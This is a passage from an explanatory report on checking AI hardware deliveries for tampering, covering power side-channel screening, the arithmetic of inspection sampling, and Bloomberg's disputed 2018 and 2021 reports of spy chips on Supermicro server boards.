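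Some researchers are looking for a quicker test that doesn't require seeing the circuits. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, note that the most reliable methods take days to weeks per device. They measured a simple microcontroller's power use during a standard task, trained a model on readings from untampered devices, and used it to flag unusual readings. A laboratory could then examine only the flagged parts. An AI accelerator's power use would be much harder to model, and a hidden circuit that did nothing during the test might barely affect the reading.

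### How many units to inspect

When a test is slow or destructive, the buyer has to rely on a sample. As before, a random sample of n units from a large delivery has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of including at least one bad unit, where p is the fraction that are bad. To reach 95% when 1% of the units are bad, the buyer needs

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

The buyer must therefore inspect 299 units. Dividing three by the fraction of bad units gives a quick estimate of the number to inspect, which is about 60 if one in twenty is bad.

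For a delivery of 1,000 units with ten bad ones, testing 258 is enough, because each good unit the buyer removes makes the remaining bad ones slightly easier to find. An imperfect test requires a larger sample. If the laboratory recognises a bad unit only half the time, the buyer of a large delivery needs to test 598 units.

Opening 299 memory chips at $10 each would destroy about $3,000 worth of hardware, while opening 299 accelerators at $30,000 each would destroy almost $9 million worth, before laboratory fees. The SL5 draft leaves buyers to decide how much of this testing they can afford.

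Finding nothing in 299 units also doesn't prove that the delivery is clean. If 50 units in a delivery of 10,000 were bad, a sample of 299 would miss all of them about 22% of the time. A buyer worried about unreliable parts may accept that risk, since a few failures in a data centre are normal, but it is less reassuring if each bad unit could leak secrets.

Sampling works worst against an attacker who needs only one unit. Suppose someone alters a single server in an order of 10,000. A random sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including it. To reach 95%, the buyer would have to inspect 9,500 servers. If the inspection destroyed them, only 500 would be left to use, with a 5% chance that the altered server was among them.

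The attacker can also choose which server to alter and when. Sampling won't detect changes made by someone who intercepts a shipment after the buyer has taken its samples. A quick check of every machine after delivery is more useful here than a thorough check of a few. For the most sensitive machines, the buyer could avoid telling suppliers which unit will go where, so that an attacker would have to alter many units to be confident of reaching the right one.

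### Bloomberg's report of implanted server chips

The best-known allegation of a targeted hardware attack also involves Supermicro, but is unrelated to the export case. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for subcontractors' factories in China to add tiny spy chips to Supermicro server boards. The chips supposedly gave attackers a way into any network that used the servers. Citing anonymous government and industry sources, Bloomberg said that the attack had affected almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that both had found the chips in 2015.

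Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test a sample of its boards, including the type illustrated in the article and some made for the companies it named. The firm found no malicious hardware.

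Bloomberg did not retract the article. In February 2021, it published a longer account of US investigations into Supermicro products, this time with some named sources who said that officials had briefed them on added chips or that they had heard about such briefings. Supermicro rejected that report too. Neither a board with one of the alleged chips nor a laboratory report on such a board seems to have appeared in public since.

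Security researchers have shown that an added chip of this general kind could work, but that is weak evidence for Bloomberg's account. No altered board has been made public, which counts against the account, because an extra chip would stay on the board for years and almost 30 companies would have had a chance to keep one. However, the companies or the government might have kept any such boards secret. The clean test results are weaker evidence than Supermicro suggested, since a sample could easily miss a few boards altered for particular customers.

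An implant like this is easier for a buyer to detect than a change inside a chip. An added component on a circuit board is much larger than a transistor, so an ordinary laboratory X-ray can show it without destroying the board. The buyer can scan every board in a sensitive order and compare the images with the board's design files and bill of materials. The buyer would still need those files from the server maker, and an implant disguised as one of the listed parts would require closer inspection.
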